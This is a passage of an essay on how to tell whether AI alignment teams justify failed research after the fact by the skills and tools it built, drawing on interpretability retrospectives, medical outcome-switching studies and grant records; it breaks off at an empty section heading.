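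The critic questioned in 2023 whether steering a model in this way was interpretability at all, and so might reply that the audit doesn't count. The Google DeepMind team agrees that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but considers the label unimportant. The label probably is unimportant for the team's own choice of work, but it should matter more to a funder, because the audit's success is a weak reason to fund another attempt at complete reverse engineering.

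Under the team's new working method, researchers validate their ideas with a *proxy task*, a test they can run today that should track progress on a longer-term problem. In exploratory projects, they may choose the task after finding something interesting. The team writes that "It's fine if the proxy task is post-hoc fit to your insights", although failing to find one after a real effort is a bad sign. This method has its own weakness, because researchers who can choose from dozens of possible tasks will often find one that makes a weak idea look good.

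The team has some protection against this. It recommends comparing every new method with the simplest alternatives and asking whether success at the task would change anyone's mind about the larger problem. It aims to check on an exploratory project after two weeks and to extend it no more than once without a proxy task. A researcher who fools herself under these rules wastes a month, so she has much less to justify afterwards than if she had wasted a year.

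Other commenters objected to the change of aims itself. One argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their work would change the world. They felt that much of the safety field had given up on solving alignment and settled for small improvements. Another replied that most progress happens that way. The team conceded that basic research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that its members disagreed about how much of it to do. If the first commenter is right, the team could have been wrong to change its aims even if its retrospective was honest.

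### Two projects with a different order of reasons

An organisation can also support a project to build capacity before anyone has chosen the technical question. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues began in Nanda's group at MATS, a programme whose purpose is to train researchers. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could beat simpler methods at detecting concepts inside a model, especially in difficult conditions. An early post was more hopeful, but the results in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025) were much more negative.

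They wrote that they had "personally learned the importance of strong baselines", meaning good simple methods to compare against. They had repeatedly been fooled by promising results whose advantage disappeared each time they tried harder to find a competing method. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win and found this discouraging. They claimed to have learned this lesson after the fact, but readers can check the claim because the paper contains the strong comparisons they would expect from researchers who had learned it.

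Smith and colleagues also cited the result among their reasons for moving away from sparse autoencoders. They were not fully independent of the project, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both pieces of work. Still, the project's technical answer influenced how a large team decided to spend its time, so the project didn't need to be justified by its training value.

At Redwood, Shlegeris chose interpretability partly because it seemed to suit his talents, and he now regrets giving them so much weight. He and Greenblatt were mostly critical when they looked back on this work, though they could easily have defended it by pointing to the skills it built, since Shlegeris thinks it taught Greenblatt a lot about language models.

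Redwood's work did produce a tool that outsiders discussed. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* suggests that causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations, could be a good way to evaluate interpretability techniques, though it couldn't show whether people would understand the explanation. The critique also uses Redwood's results as evidence against the field's main ambition. Redwood's researchers had refined their explanation of one simple behaviour in a two-layer model four times, and by their own measure it still accounted for only 86 per cent of the model's performance. Redwood had built the tool for interpretability research, and it helped to support an argument for doing less of that research.

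Redwood's experience is also a warning for Google DeepMind. In 2025 the team told researchers to choose problems that suited their skills, which is close to the reasoning Shlegeris regrets. The team has better grounds for this advice, because it can point to particular problems where those skills have already helped, whereas Shlegeris was guessing. But researchers are likely to overestimate how much the world needs their own skills.

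All of these cases have public documents that let readers compare earlier and later reasons, and they differ in when skills or training entered the argument. They can't show how often alignment teams rationalize, because teams that publish frank accounts of their disappointments are probably unusual, and a team that quietly changed its aims may have left nothing to compare. Nanda also took part in most of the interpretability work described here, so those examples are not independent. The early plans and later assessments often came from different people, which makes it hard to say that any one person changed their story.

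| Case | Technical goal | Capacity rationale before | Capacity rationale after | Evidence of later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious interpretability, 2019 to 2025 | Understand a network almost completely. | Olah wanted new researchers to help change machine learning. | Google DeepMind argued that the field's skills suit other safety problems, and used this to choose new work. | Anthropic's interpretability researchers repaired a safety test, using a very simple method. |
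| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, 2024 | Make any activity inside a model readable. | The team's later account of why it began mentions only technical hopes. | The team kept the technique as a tool for exploring unfamiliar behaviour. | It helped the team find flaws in its own data, though simpler methods might have done so too. |
| Kantamneni and Engels's project at MATS, 2025 | Find out whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. | MATS exists to train researchers. | They learned to look for strong comparisons. | Smith and colleagues cited the result when they changed direction, but the two groups shared members. |
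| Redwood's interpretability work, from 2021 | Explain how a model produces its behaviour. | Shlegeris thought that his existing skills suited the field. | He credits Greenblatt with a deeper understanding of models, but still criticises the choice. | A critic of the field discussed causal scrubbing and used its results. Much of Greenblatt's work stayed unpublished. |

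## What have other fields found by comparing plans with final reports?

To find out how often researchers swap one justification for another, someone would have to compare a large number of plans with the final reports, including plans that teams would rather not revisit. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment research, but people have done it in medicine, in psychology and for some public research grants. They found that researchers often drop or add measures of success without telling the reader. But researchers tend to report fewer side benefits, the nearest equivalent of capacity, than they promised to funders.

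### Outcomes that disappear from medical trials

Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers normally enter a *primary outcome* in a public registry. This is the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of patients who die within a year. They also list secondary outcomes, such as blood pressure. The entry is dated, so outsiders can check for outcome switching.

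Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, a researcher found the latest plan from before it started, listed the planned outcomes and searched the published paper for each one. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic then reviewed everything again. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. The team put its records online for anyone to dispute, and knows of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it identified.

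In 58 trials, or 87 per cent, the authors departed from the plan without saying so. They correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new.

The 87 per cent includes some fairly minor omissions, since a typical trial had about 12 secondary outcomes and leaving out one was enough for it to be counted. When an alignment team misses its technical goal and stops mentioning it, the closer comparison is a trial with an unreported primary outcome, which was the case for 19 per cent of the trials.

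A discrepancy also doesn't show that anyone was hiding a bad result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier comparisons, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31 per cent. Eight of those comparisons looked at how discrepancies affected the results and found that they favoured statistically significant findings in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything the researchers had measured.

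Goldacre's team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change, because there are often good reasons to change a plan. The team followed the same rule in its own study, telling readers that it had added two measures at the end that were not in its original protocol.

Making plans public may improve reporting. At the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 19 of the 22 trials had a full public protocol, and authors correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes. At the two journals where no trial had one, authors correctly reported 5 of 13. Those two journals together supplied only eight trials and may attract different research, so the difference could have other explanations. Even at the *New England Journal*, authors correctly reported fewer than half of the secondary outcomes.

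Announcement posts for alignment projects are usually much vaguer than registry entries, so the same check would find fewer clear breaches. It would be hard to tell whether the teams had kept to their plans or had stated them in terms too vague to breach.

### How much difference does the choice of outcome make?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) give some idea of how much researchers might gain by choosing their outcome late in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, funded by the same American government institute. No trial published before 2000 was registered before publication, but every later one was.

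| Effect on the primary outcome | Before 2000, not registered first | 2000 or later, registered first |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 trials | 2 trials |
| No significant effect | 12 trials | 22 trials |
| Significant harm | 1 trial | 1 trial |

The share of trials with a significant benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent. Yet 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart or circulatory health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

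Luck would produce some of these extra benefits. By the usual statistical test, a useless treatment has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure, and about a 26 per cent chance of looking so on at least one of 12 independent measures. Twelve trials out of 25 is well above that, so some of the benefits were probably real unless the researchers measured far more than 12 things. But a funder might never have paid for such a large trial to obtain them, just as a funder might never have paid for the team's project to obtain its platform.

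Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer that registration caused the fall. Over the same period, ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. They think tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, because about 60 per cent of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo. Their figure of 8 per cent may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials, of which 33, or about 28 per cent, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

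A disappointing trial can also be worth its cost for the answer alone, without counting the staff it trained. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone treatment in women after the menopause. Two of Kaplan and Irvin's later trials came from it, and one found no significant effect on heart disease while the other found harm. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that put the return at about $140 for every dollar spent, because publishing the results may have prevented many deaths.

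### Reporting the result and talking about something else

Researchers can report the right outcome and still draw attention away from it, which medical researchers call *spin*. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) examined 72 trials from December 2006 whose primary outcomes were not significant. Two readers looked for wording that made the treatment sound beneficial anyway or distracted from the nonsignificant result, without assuming anything about motives. They found spin in the conclusions of 58 per cent of the abstracts and 50 per cent of the main texts. The conclusions of almost a quarter of the abstracts discussed only how effective the treatment was.

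Spin still seems to be common, though often in milder forms. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* looked at 59 similar trials from 2019 and 2020 and found no spin in 47 per cent. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017) combined several earlier checks and found a high level of spin in the conclusions of 30 per cent of abstracts, for example because the authors had recommended the treatment or hadn't mentioned that the primary outcome was not significant.

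The first version of Redwood's injury-classifier paper had a similar problem, but outsiders could object because it included the disappointing figures. If a retrospective discusses at length what the team learned but gives no measurement of the technical result, readers can't tell how big a shortfall the discussion is distracting them from.

### Registered reports in psychology

Some psychology journals have tried to remove the temptation to make results look good by offering *registered reports*. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

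The gap is very large, but the two groups had different authors and subjects. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, because they can publish a negative result. The study calls it plausible that the format reduces publication bias, false positives or both, but doesn't claim to show how much of the gap this explains.

Publishing a plan without the early review seems to do much less. In 193 psychology studies with only a published plan, an average of about 69 per cent of the results were positive, compared with 68 per cent in 193 similar studies without one.

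One reason may be that many researchers don't follow their plans closely. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 published plans with the papers that followed. Authors left out planned hypotheses in 52 per cent of the studies, added new ones in 57 per cent, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18 per cent. They demoted a main hypothesis to a secondary one in only two studies, though perhaps few of them had ranked their hypotheses. If alignment teams behave similarly, their reports will more often omit a technical goal that has stopped being the main aim than list it as a secondary one.

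These results suggest that funders should not expect too much from written proposals. Researchers may also need the kind of security that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its biologists, so that an honest negative answer won't count against them.

### Side benefits that researchers promise to funders

Registry entries rarely list trained staff or useful software as outcomes, so the trials and experiments provide little evidence about capacity. Grant proposals are more informative. The National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research in the United States, judges proposals by their intellectual merit, meaning the potential to advance knowledge, and by their *broader impacts*, meaning the potential to benefit society (NSF, 2022). It deliberately does not prescribe what these benefits should be. They may come from the research itself or from accompanying activities, so applicants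 can include the training of students.

*Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology* (2015) tracked such promises over the decade from 2000. Most earlier studies could use only public abstracts, because the foundation keeps other documents confidential. This study also used declined proposals, summaries of the reviewers' discussions and final project reports. For most kinds of benefit, researchers reported roughly as many activities as they had proposed, but they proposed more than twice as many activities to involve under-represented groups as they later reported. Reviewers often did not comment on the promised benefits, and many project reports contained too little detail to show whether the researchers had done what they promised.

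*From intent to impact* (2023) made a wider comparison between the abstracts of funded projects and the public reports that researchers write at the end, and found significantly fewer broader impacts in the reports. The number fell across the foundation's directorates and for every type of benefit except those that went to already advantaged groups, which increased. The study questions whether the foundation's system can capture how good the benefits were, but doesn't conclude that scientists were dishonest in their proposals.

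*Assessing the Outputs, Outcomes, and Impacts of Science Communication* (2024) found the same kind of gap among 128 Swiss projects to communicate science to the public. Almost a third of the applications promised a long-term impact, but only 15.6 per cent of the projects reported any impact. Half of those projects described an effect on science, in some cases a lasting change in how academics understood work with the public. Such a change is a capacity benefit for the researchers, although the projects were meant to serve the public.

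These three studies mostly found no more benefits in final reports than in proposals. This counts against the idea that researchers routinely add side benefits once they know their results, to rescue disappointing projects. If they did, final reports would probably list more benefits than proposals.

The evidence is fairly weak, however. Applicants have a strong reason to promise a lot because they are competing for money, and less reason to write a thorough report once they have spent it. The studies also counted benefits across all kinds of projects, most of which had probably not failed, so extra benefits reported by a few failed teams would hardly change the averages. A count also can't show how much a team relies on each benefit to justify its project. A team might promise three side benefits, deliver one, and then justify the project entirely by that one.

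These studies point to another problem that alignment funders should worry about. A team may sincerely promise to build capacity, fail to do so, and never mention it again. This would not be rationalization, but the original proposal would still have exaggerated the project's value.

### Benefits that appear when someone asks

Final reports can also miss real capacity, because their templates may not include the right questions. In *Five lessons to deal with uncertainty in research impact evaluation*, Lonsdale and Seruwagi (2023) describe how they evaluated research on health in humanitarian crises. They counted capacity, including changes in researchers' ability to do similar work, as one of four kinds of impact. One team had run a trial that was too small to give a reliable answer. When the evaluators asked about failure, they learned that the team had gained expertise and was already applying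 it to new research. They think nobody would have recognised this benefit otherwise.

This team, in a field far from AI, missed its technical goal and justified the project by the capacity it had built. The justification may well be sound, since the team had found a use for what it had learned. But asking people about a failure also encourages them to look for a benefit.

The evaluators were often unsure what to count as an impact. For example, they wondered whether to count a project inspiring a junior data collector to start a PhD, and they put some of these cases under "other". They also noticed that teams whose research had influenced policy usually knew who had used it. Lonsdale and Seruwagi suggest that if researchers have no idea what happened after they published, the answer may be "not much". They also warn that evaluators depend on people who agree to help, and that these people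 may not be typical.

Evaluators sometimes help write the aims they then test. Belcher, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and improving the contributions of university research to social innovation*, assessed three completed doctoral projects, including one on sanitation in the Niger Delta. They held a workshop with each student to set out how the project was supposed to bring about change. They then compared this account with documents and interviews, and asked people whether the same changes would have happened without the project. They concluded that the capacity, relationships and other benefits built through the process of research were at least as important as the new knowledge.

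Their question about what would have happened anyway is a good one that most retrospectives leave out. But the method can't show that a student valued capacity from the start, because she described her aims after she had finished. One of the accounts, for a project on truth-telling after the war in Uganda, lists the student's own career development as an aim. It may have been one, but the experiment with photographs suggests that someone could easily add such an aim later. Belcher's team also read the original proposals, which offers some protection against this. However, the team chose projects that already seemed likely to have had an effect, so the results can't show how often research builds capacity.

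### Why evaluations become success stories

FailSpace was a British research project about why people in the arts so rarely acknowledge failure. It received almost £350,000 of public money. In *Failures in impact evaluation*, Jancovich, Pitches and Stevenson (2025) describe the project's findings, then compare its results with what the researchers had promised.

The project's researchers spoke to artists, managers, funders and policymakers in workshops and about 80 interviews. They found that people mostly associated evaluation with justifying their funding, and much less with learning how to improve. Some participants would discuss failure in private but wouldn't write down anything that someone might later use against them. When an employee at one organisation mentioned the possibility of failure in a draft funding application, colleagues pressed to have the mention removed.

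Funders saw themselves as more open than this. Several said they would be more likely to fund someone who had learned from a failure than someone who sent them an unbelievable report. But when the researchers asked for examples of failures in funded work that the funders had acknowledged and learned from, the funders generally couldn't think of any. A few agreed to change their forms to make applicants describe at the outset what success and failure would look like. Applicants responded well to this, but at the end they still tended to emphasise their successes.

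Jancovich and colleagues had promised in their own funding application to change attitudes, behaviour and policy in the arts. They could easily have reported success, since more than a thousand professionals had taken part in workshops and readers had opened the project's book 38,000 times. They argue that these figures show interest but don't prove that anyone's attitude had changed. Their first survey went to 300 people and brought 100 replies, and 68 per cent of those said the research had challenged their thinking. A year after publishing the findings, they sent the survey to 500 people and received seven replies. They also invited organisations to write about a failure for a trade publication, and none agreed.

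Few researchers publish such an unflattering comparison of their promises and results. Even so, the authors had to judge themselves by definitions they wrote afterwards. Their method asks teams to define degrees of success and failure at the start, but they hadn't yet invented it when they applied for funding.

They also conclude that publishing their failures has turned one part of the project from a "conflicted" success into a "resilient" one. That may be fair, because other researchers can now learn from their experience. But it counts admitting failure as one of the project's successes. An alignment team could do the same with a frank retrospective, and a reader would still need to ask whether the lessons were worth the project's cost.

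### When the question should change

A clinical trial is unusually easy to compare with its plan. Its researchers know in advance which treatment they will test and how they will judge it, and a primary outcome such as death means the same thing at the end as at the start. There are also many trials, so researchers can count how many kept to their plans.

Exploratory research often starts with a question or measure that turns out to be poor, as happened to Redwood with its injury task and to Google DeepMind with its score for sparse autoencoders. Either team would have wasted more time if it had kept its original measure for consistency. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that even in experimental psychology, following a plan isn't always feasible or desirable, though readers need to know when researchers have departed from it.

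The percentages from medicine and psychology therefore can't serve as a benchmark for alignment. A team might depart from its plan in every project and be right each time. The timing of the change and whether the team discloses it matter more. A team that announces in its third month that it will build a platform instead of a training method can still fail at the new aim, but if it waits until the platform works and the method doesn't, it is choosing an aim it has already achieved.

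## Which patterns in proposals and retrospectives would reveal rationalization?

A reader can compare what a team wrote before and after the results to find out whether the team chose its aim after achieving it. This takes five steps.

1. Collect the latest version of the proposal from before the results, any updates the team posted during the work, and any comments its funders made at the time.
2. List every benefit in the proposal. Copy the sentence, and note how much of the case rests on that benefit and what result would show that it hadn't appeared.
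3. Make the same list from the retrospective, preferably with the help of a second person who hasn't seen the first list.
4. Match the two lists. Mark each benefit as kept, dropped or added, and note any change in its weight.
5. Look for later use. Find out who relies on the tools, where the trained people work now, and what the team did next.

The second step often finds a benefit with no real measure. In 2023 a group asked for money on Manifund, a website where people post proposals and donors discuss them in public, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its stated goal was to "assess" over six months whether this approach was viable, but it also expected to gather enough evidence to "confirm" that it was. It would measure its work in papers, which a team can submit whether or not its approach is viable. A reader should therefore list papers as a measure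 of output and note that the proposal set no threshold for viability.

Other projects on the website have both a proposal and a closing report. In *Understanding SAE features using Sparse Feature Circuits*, Heindrich asked for $11,000 to find out what activates the features of a sparse autoencoder. He planned to trace the circuits, or connected parts of the model, that produce each feature.

| Benefit | Proposal | Closing report | Match |
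|---|---|---|---|
| Explain features by tracing circuits | The main aim | He tried this in several subject areas and found the circuits too spread out. | Dropped, with a reason |
| Find out whether a feature still recognises its concept in unfamiliar data | Not mentioned | The main result. No feature reliably beat a linear probe on all the unfamiliar data. | Added |
| Skills, tools or contacts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

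Heindrich changed his technical goal, but openly, and he had named widely spread circuits in advance as a likely cause of failure. He didn't mention capacity, although he worked on the project for eight months and must have learned something. Manifund's closing form has a heading for major changes from the original proposal, which probably made it easier to be open about this one.

Manifund's *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment* doesn't clearly fit a pattern of rationalization. Lawrence Chan asked for about $30,000 for three months of independent research, starting with adversarial training. He wrote that he would consider the effort a failure without at least two literature reviews, a blog post, and a toy problem with preliminary results. Few proposals set such a clear threshold. His closing report instead describes two papers on the theory of interpretability, and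 doesn't mention the threshold or the literature reviews. Most readers would probably prefer two papers to two reviews, so it would be unreasonable to call the project a failure on a technicality. Chan explained that other groups had taken up adversarial training in the meantime and named some of their work, so readers can check the dates.

Evan Hubinger, a donor, warned before there were any results that this grant might achieve little except to keep Chan "learning and doing work", though he thought this would still be worth something. Chan's proposal and report never defend the grant as a way to build capacity. If Hubinger defended it that way now, a reader who had seen only the proposal would wrongly conclude that he had come up with the reason afterwards.

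### Seven signs and their innocent explanations

The matched lists may show that capacity is prominent in the retrospective but absent from the proposal. That makes the justification post hoc but not necessarily a rationalization, because the team may have built something it hadn't planned. Neuronpedia, for example, started as an idea for a game. According to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, it became open-source interpretability infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, and four other funders later supported it. The post picks out grants that went well, so it can't show how often this happens.

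A claimed lesson can also be too vague to be wrong, as when Redwood Research said it had learned a lot about running this kind of project. Chan's conclusions were more specific. He had helped model networks as if they computed with simple on-off logic, and he became convinced that this picture was incorrect because it leaves out how features inhibit one another. An experiment could prove him wrong. A vague claim can still be honest if the team gained tacit knowledge, but the team should then be able to do something faster or better than before.

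If a team praises its tools in a retrospective without naming a user, the tools may have none. It may also be too early to expect users, or the users may work at companies that don't discuss their methods. A reader can ask the team for one name and ask that person what they would have used otherwise. Shlegeris did something similar when he asked a researcher at Anthropic about the injury-classifier paper.

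Hardly any team compares its project with a cheaper way to train the same people. Honest teams leave this out too, because nobody asked them and they would have to guess the answer, so the omission is weak evidence that any one team is rationalizing. A funder would learn more by asking for the comparison and seeing whether the team makes a serious attempt at it.

When a team justifies a project by the skills and infrastructure it built, it is a bad sign if the trained staff left the field altogether or nobody outside the team ever ran the code. It is a weaker sign if, a year or two later, the staff have left the team or nobody maintains the code. People who leave can take their skills somewhere more useful, as staff at Redwood Research pointed out before their project had results. Joseph Bloom, for example, used a Manifund grant to release a software library for sparse autoencoders, and he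 now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. Abandoned code may have helped people for a year before something better replaced it.

If a team says after every project, whatever the result, that it learned a lot, the claim gives a funder no information about a particular failure. It could still be true every time, especially if training was the purpose. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters asked for money to change careers. He wrote that he could fail by not shipping useful research or code and by not connecting with the community. He later reported that this grant and another had funded his move and led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit. He can fairly justify the grant by the capacity it built, because he requested the money to build it.

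Finally, if a team's next project repeats the mistakes it said it had learned from, the team may not have believed its own lessons, although a new funder or employer may also have wanted something else. Chan's planned next steps, for example, followed from his conclusions, but he was deciding between several jobs and might not have been free to take those steps.

A team that mentions the skills and infrastructure it built only after failures seems to be making excuses, but a team that mentions them after every project seems to be doing so out of habit. Such claims would be more convincing if the team sometimes admitted that a project had taught it very little.

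Counting the signs of rationalization can mislead a reader, because several of them can have one cause. A team that writes its retrospective in an afternoon will probably give vague lessons, name no users and make no comparisons. That suggests the team was in a hurry, and the three signs together are hardly stronger evidence of rationalization than any one of them alone.

### How much does a claim of learning tell a reader?

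A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a failed project built useful capacity. If a reader initially thinks this is 50 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 1, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. The percentages in this table are invented.

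| Evidence | Chance if the project built capacity | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | 50 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team says it learned a lot. | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The team doesn't say this. | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Outside teams reuse the tools. | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| No outside team reuses them. | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

The team's claim that its tools are useful is weak evidence, because most teams would say so whether or not it was true. Reuse by people outside the team is much stronger evidence, since tools that aren't useful are rarely reused. If the reader already knows about the reuse, the team's claim raises the probability that the tools are useful only from 89 to 91 per cent, even if the two are independent.

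On these numbers, a team not saying it learned a lot is more informative than a team saying it did, because nearly every team says so. A lack of outside users is only moderate evidence that a team didn't build capacity, because many teams gain private skills that no outsider could use.

The result for reuse depends heavily on the assumption that only 5 per cent of projects with no useful capacity would have their tools reused. An outside team might try a tool because it is new, find that it saves no time, and drop it. If that happened to 20 per cent of these projects, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the reader's estimate would be 67 per cent, so it is worth checking whether the team kept using the tool.

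Judging whether a team is rationalizing, and not just whether its capacity is real, requires knowing how much more often each sign appears in rationalizing teams than in honest ones. If both kinds of team almost always leave out the comparison with cheaper training, the omission has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of rationalization. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for alignment projects.

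### A study of many projects

Researchers could estimate some of these rates by running the matching procedure on many projects. Suppose they find 20 projects that reached their technical goal and 20 that missed it (these numbers are also invented).

| | Proposals that mention capacity | Retrospectives that mention capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 6 | 7 |
| 20 failures | 6 | 17 |

Both groups mentioned capacity equally often at the start, so the later gap doesn't exist because the failed projects were always more about training. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since a gap this large in either direction would appear about three times in 1,000 if successful and failed teams were equally likely to mention capacity afterwards. The result suggests that failure leads teams to bring up capacity.

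This doesn't prove that the failed teams were rationalizing, because successful teams don't need a second justification for their projects. A team whose training method works will write about the method and may not mention a useful platform it also built. The failed teams might therefore be describing their capacity accurately. People may also learn more from failure, because they have to work out what went wrong.

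The researchers could separate these explanations by asking all 40 teams what capacity their project left behind, then checking whether other groups use it. If other groups use the failed teams' tools about as often as the successful teams' tools, the successful teams probably just didn't mention theirs. If the failed teams claim as much capacity but have far fewer outside users, they are probably setting a lower standard for what counts as capacity.

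The researchers should also follow each project individually, because totals hide some of the changes. In the example, at least 11 failed teams must have started citing capacity after the results, but the number could be as high as 14 if three of the six teams that had promised capacity stopped mentioning it. Among the successful teams, anywhere from one to seven could have started citing it.

Someone who has read only the proposal and the technical results should decide which projects failed. If the teams decided for themselves, some would lower the standard and count their failures as successes. Mid-project updates would also help, because a team that started to talk about its platform while it still expected the method to work was probably not looking for an excuse.

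### Missing documents

The hardest part of this study would be finding the documents, because public proposals can be incomplete. Neel Nanda, who commented on Heindrich's proposal, had seen a more detailed version than the public one. A benefit that seems new in a retrospective may therefore have been in a document that only the donors read. Applicants may be especially reluctant to say publicly that a project would help their careers.

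Many teams never write a retrospective, and these may include the ones that gained least. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, avoided relying on retrospectives by starting from the fund's list of grants. The fund supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future, including work on AI safety. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and searched online for the results of the other 23. He judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money.

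Sempere was at first inclined to treat these grants as failures. When he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced results that were unpublished or hard to find. Researchers who count a missing retrospective as a failed project will make the same mistake.

They can at least work out how much the missing documents could change the result. Suppose another ten failed teams in the invented study wrote nothing. The share of failed teams that mention capacity would fall from 85 per cent to 57 per cent if none of the ten would have mentioned it, and rise to 90 per cent if all of them would have. Both figures are well above the 35 per cent for successful teams, so the gap would remain in this case, provided the successful teams had all written something.

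Reading hundreds of documents is slow, and language models could do some of it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares study plans with published papers, and explains why giving both documents to a chatbot isn't enough. Small changes to the instructions can change the answers a lot. The paper cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which a colon in the required format changed models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Those models are now old, but a study would still need to settle the wording of its instructions in advance. A chatbot's answer to one question can also influence its answer to the next.

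In RegCheck, a person decides what to compare. The software finds relevant passages in both documents, and a language model then judges each point separately, quoting the exact text so the user can check it. The model can also answer that there isn't enough evidence. In one made-up example, a trial had planned to measure body weight, but the software found no mention of it in the paper. The tool doesn't report the measure as dropped, because it might be in a supplement. Similarly, a team might describe its capacity in a different blog post from its results.

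Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating how accurate the tool is. Alignment proposals would probably be harder to code than their example, because a model would have to judge how much weight a team gave a benefit as well as whether the team mentioned it. Two people should therefore code a sample by hand to check how often the model's codes match theirs. Project outcomes should be hidden from both the people and the model, which would be difficult for famous cases because the retrospective may be in the model's training data. The tool can run entirely on a user's own computers, so a funder could compare confidential proposals without sending them to an AI company.

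### A short advance record

Teams could make all of this easier by writing a short record at the start. For the team with the training method and the platform, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Capacity sought | A platform for collecting human judgments that other groups can run without our help |
| Weight | A quarter of the project's value if everything works. We wouldn't do the project for this alone. |
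| Measure | At least two outside groups run experiments on the platform within a year of the project's end. We think this is 40 per cent likely. |
| Cheaper alternative | Two software engineers could probably build the platform in six months. |
| Stopping point | If no outside group has agreed to try it by month nine, we will stop developing it for other people. |

Each entry makes one of the signs easier to check. If the method fails and the platform finds its two users, then by the record the project delivered about a quarter of what the team hoped for. The team can still argue that the platform turned out to be worth more than it expected, but it would have to explain what it had learned since. The stopping point also makes the team consider the platform before it knows how much it will want the platform to make up for a failed method.

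Teams may not take such a record seriously if it is only another question on a form. Manifund requires applicants to name the most likely causes and outcomes of their project failing. One applicant, whose paper had already appeared, answered that the project had so far been a success.

Someone also has to read the record. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3 per cent of reviewers for medical journals said they had examined information in a trial registry in the past two years.

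### Funders that record predictions

Some funders already write down what they expect from a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's write-up for each grant included an optional table where staff could predict that something would happen by a certain date and say how confident they were. Some predictions were about capacity. In one, an employee gave a 60 per cent chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months, and more senior people within six to nine months.

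By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. They had marked 743 of the 1,345 that had come due as true or false. Their confidence was about right overall, so things they thought 60 per cent likely happened roughly 60 per cent of the time. When they were at least 90 per cent confident, they were right only slightly more than half the time, but this is based on just eight predictions.

They were less good at telling which events would happen. Prieto measured this with the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 per cent prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50 per cent.

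If the staff who study a grant can do only a little better than that, a missed prediction is weak evidence that the team did badly. A funder would need many records to see whether a team usually overestimates the capacity it will build.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports similar results. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health programmes, and it publishes its predictions. Of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had known outcomes. Its researchers were slightly too optimistic about things they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about things they thought unlikely. Of the events they had thought 10 to 20 per cent likely, 25 per cent happened.

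GiveWell thought it had learned more from the predictions it couldn't check on time. In January 2022 its staff gave a 60 per cent chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. An alignment team could easily have the same problem if it predicts that "our next labelling project will take half as long" and never runs another one.

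Outside reviewers could make predictions as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) recommends that reviewers of science proposals forecast the results, so that officials can later compare the forecasts with what happened. First-time reviewers were able to follow the process without much work, but that doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate.

### What the records cost

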